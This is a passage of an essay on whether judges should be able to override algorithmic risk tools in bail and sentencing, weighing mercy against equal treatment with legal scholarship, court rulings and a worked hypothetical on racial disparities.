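Dan Markel, a criminal law scholar, objected to mercy because similar offenders do not all receive it. In his 2004 article *Against Mercy*, which Hessick quotes, he argued that people entitled to the same liberties should receive similar punishments for similar crimes. He accepted leniency for reasons connected with the offender's choice to commit the crime or with the crime's severity, but he called this justice rather than mercy. He considered leniency for other reasons arbitrary.

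Under Markel's test, a judge could give a 19-year-old a shorter sentence because he had less self-control, but not because his mother is dying. The second reason would probably fail even if the judge applied it to every offender with a dying parent, so Markel asked for more than consistency. Someone can accept his demand for equal treatment without accepting his narrow list of relevant reasons, and Hessick treats the two as separate arguments.

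According to *Mercy in Context*, many of mercy's critics and defenders assume that mercy lies outside criminal justice. The defenders see it as a necessary correction to a rigid system, and the critics see it as a threat to equality.

Sunstein's argument for equality does not depend on a theory of punishment. In an interview with The Regulatory Review, *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), he compares noise to a lottery in which the outcome of a disability claim depends on which judge hears it. In *Governing by Algorithm* (2022), he argues that algorithms prevent this unequal treatment by eliminating noise. He accepts that they can also encode discrimination if unfair treatment has shaped the facts they use or the outcome they predict. In *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, Mills (2023) largely accepts Sunstein's theory but argues that empirical and technical problems could still lead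 to misuse.

An algorithm produces the same result for any two defendants with the same recorded facts, but this treats them equally only if the record includes every important fact.

Hessick replies to Markel that a flexible system is not random, although some of its results may look random. She agrees with him that American judges should have to explain their sentences and face proper review. In Australia and New Zealand, judges kept their discretion while appeal courts gradually settled which factors count. Sentences there still vary from judge to judge, but less than they otherwise would.

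Hessick also cites the legal scholar Russell Covey, who claims that making sentences more uniform always makes them less proportionate. The model that imitated New York's bail judges suggests that this kind of trade-off can be avoided, at least for predictions of risk, since it was more consistent and more accurate than the judges. Uniformity makes decisions fit people less well only if judges were using their freedom to respond to relevant facts.

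### Writing leniency into the rule

If judges have a good reason for leniency, lawmakers can often put it in the rule. Virginia could stop adding 13 points for being under 30, or keep the score as a prediction and set a more generous cutoff for offenders under 23. Every eligible young person would then benefit, whereas judges using their discretion gave diversion to only about one in five young high scorers.

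Lawmakers would also have to defend the policy openly. Writing Virginia judges' leniency towards women into the cutoff would invite a constitutional challenge, whereas a cutoff that favoured anyone caring for a small child would cover fathers too. The Loomis ruling does not settle whether a more lenient cutoff for women would be lawful. The justices accepted COMPAS's use of sex because it made predictions more accurate, and Loomis had not argued that it violated his right to equal protection.

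Barkow and Hessick would answer that no list of reasons can be complete. Few lawmakers would think to list the case of a defendant whose check-ins would keep her from her dying mother. Other reasons are familiar but become less reliable once they appear on a form. If expressing remorse reduced a score by three points, defence lawyers would advise their clients to express it, and someone would still have to judge who meant it.

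How much discretion is worth keeping therefore depends partly on how often good overrides are made for unusual reasons. A court could begin to find out by recording judges' reasons for overrides for a year. It could then add the common and sound ones to its policy table and leave judges free to act on the rest. This would resemble the gradual, case-by-case lawmaking that Hessick prefers.

### Oversight that does not correct the tool

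Officials can answer criticism of a tool by pointing out that a judge is free to override it. Ben Green, who ran the experiments with Chen on how lay people use risk scores, argues that requiring human oversight can legitimise a flawed tool without correcting it.

The Loomis ruling is open to this criticism. COMPAS's maker kept the formula secret, and nobody had completed a study of how well the tool predicted for Wisconsin's population. The justices allowed its use with written warnings, including one that some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. A judge who reads this does not learn how large the error might be or which offenders it affects, so she cannot correct for it. The Pennsylvania judges who told Pruss they did not know about their tool could not have corrected its errors either.

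Green's point is a reason to test the tool, and judges' ability to catch its errors, before relying on either. It does not justify removing the judge, because a flawed tool would then operate with no check.

In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raise the same doubt about UK laws that treat human involvement as a safeguard. They compare two ways to help officials with uncertain predictions, such as predictions of reoffending risk. The system could withhold an uncertain prediction, so the official decides unaided, or show it with a yellow warning flag. They prefer the flag on legal grounds, because withholding predictions would deprive some groups of the tool's help more often than others. They say it is uncertain whether flags would improve decisions.

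Flagging uncertain predictions might not help much at bail. Sargeant and colleagues call a prediction most uncertain when the two outcomes are equally likely. In the New Mexico courts, that was roughly true of released defendants with the worst failure-to-appear score, so the flag would fall mainly on people already rated high risk. A judge might take it as a reminder that about half of them would appear, or as further evidence against them.

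### Six ways to handle overrides

| Design | What it would preserve | What it would lose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | The same result for the same recorded facts | Private information, mercy and a judge who answers for the decision | Simulations, plus automatic release for minor charges in Kentucky |
| Free override | Private information and mercy | Consistency, and protection from a judge's bias | In use and widely studied |
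| Override with written reasons | The same, with reasons that others can check | Time, and perhaps some leniency | In use in Kentucky and Virginia, but mixed with other changes |
| Override only towards leniency | Mercy, and protection from harsh overrides | The judge's ability to act on dangers the tool misses | Suggested by studies of harsh overrides |
| Feedback and training | The judge's full discretion | Little, unless the feedback misleads | Proposed by Goh and colleagues |
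| Discretion only for judges with good records | Useful private information | Mercy that makes a judge's record look worse | Suggested by the study of 62 judges |

Kentucky's automatic release programme is the closest thing to a real test of automation, but it automated only release, so its good results are weak evidence for letting an algorithm jail people. Full automation would also apply any bias in a tool to every case, and in Virginia it would have widened the gap between young and older defendants.

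A requirement to give written reasons can influence judges' decisions, depending on which overrides it covers. In Virginia, judges generally have to give a reason only for lenient overrides, which gives busy judges a small incentive to choose jail. In Kentucky, Albright's estimate of the recommendation's effect probably partly reflects judges' reluctance to explain harsh overrides, because the duty to give a reason began at the same time as the recommendation.

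If judges could **override only towards leniency**, they could release someone the tool recommended jailing but could not jail someone it recommended releasing. In a hypothetical court, 100 white and 100 Black defendants are alike in every relevant respect. The tool recommends jail for 20 in each group, and 10 of each 20 care for small children.

The judge frees all 10 white carers but only 4 of the Black carers. She also jails 8 white and 16 Black defendants whom the tool would release.

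| Rule | White defendants jailed | Black defendants jailed | Total jailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the tool | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Free override | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Override only towards leniency | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| Follow the tool, but release all carers | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The lenient-only rule frees the 24 people she jailed against the tool's advice, and nobody does worse than under the tool alone. But she still jails six Black carers whose white counterparts go home. Markel's objection would apply to them, even though each received what the tool recommended. A written exception for carers would free all six, but it would not help someone with an equally good reason that nobody had listed.

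If judges could override a tool only to be more lenient, the amount of unequal leniency left would depend on how often the tool recommends the harsher option. New York City's tool recommends release on recognizance in most cases, so this rule would remove most of the racial gap in how judges treat its recommendations. Virginia's tool did not recommend diversion for about two-thirds of eligible defendants, and judges could still favour white defendants among them.

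The rule would also stop a judge from jailing someone who had, for instance, just threatened a witness. Courts could handle such cases in a separate detention hearing where the prosecutor must present evidence. Anwar and colleagues found that judges could make fewer harsh overrides without affecting public safety, which suggests that these hearings need not be common.

Goh and colleagues proposed in 2025 that New York City train its judges and regularly send them information about the tool. Judges would learn, for example, that 90% of released defendants with a release recommendation attended every court date, and that a violent felony charge does not make someone less likely to return to court. Goh and colleagues want judges to keep their discretion for unusual cases and otherwise follow the tool.

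Giving judges feedback could make them harsher if it covered only the people they had released. A fairer report would also include how often defendants like those a judge jailed came to court after her colleagues released them.

A court could allow overrides only by judges whose past overrides improved on the algorithm's recommendations, and require the others to follow it. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, a minority of judges improved on the algorithm.

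The court would need a lot of data to identify the low-skill judges. The average judge in that study decided about 600 cases in nearly three and a half years. With a typical release rate, her misconduct rate would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, while the high-skill and low-skill groups differed by 5 points. For a judge with 100 cases, the margin would be nearly 8 points. Once the court bound a judge to the tool, the court would also be unable to learn whether her own decisions had improved.

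A good record on this measure also doesn't show that a judge is merciful. A judge who knowingly accepted more risk from parents of small children could lose her discretion because of it, even if she treated every parent alike.
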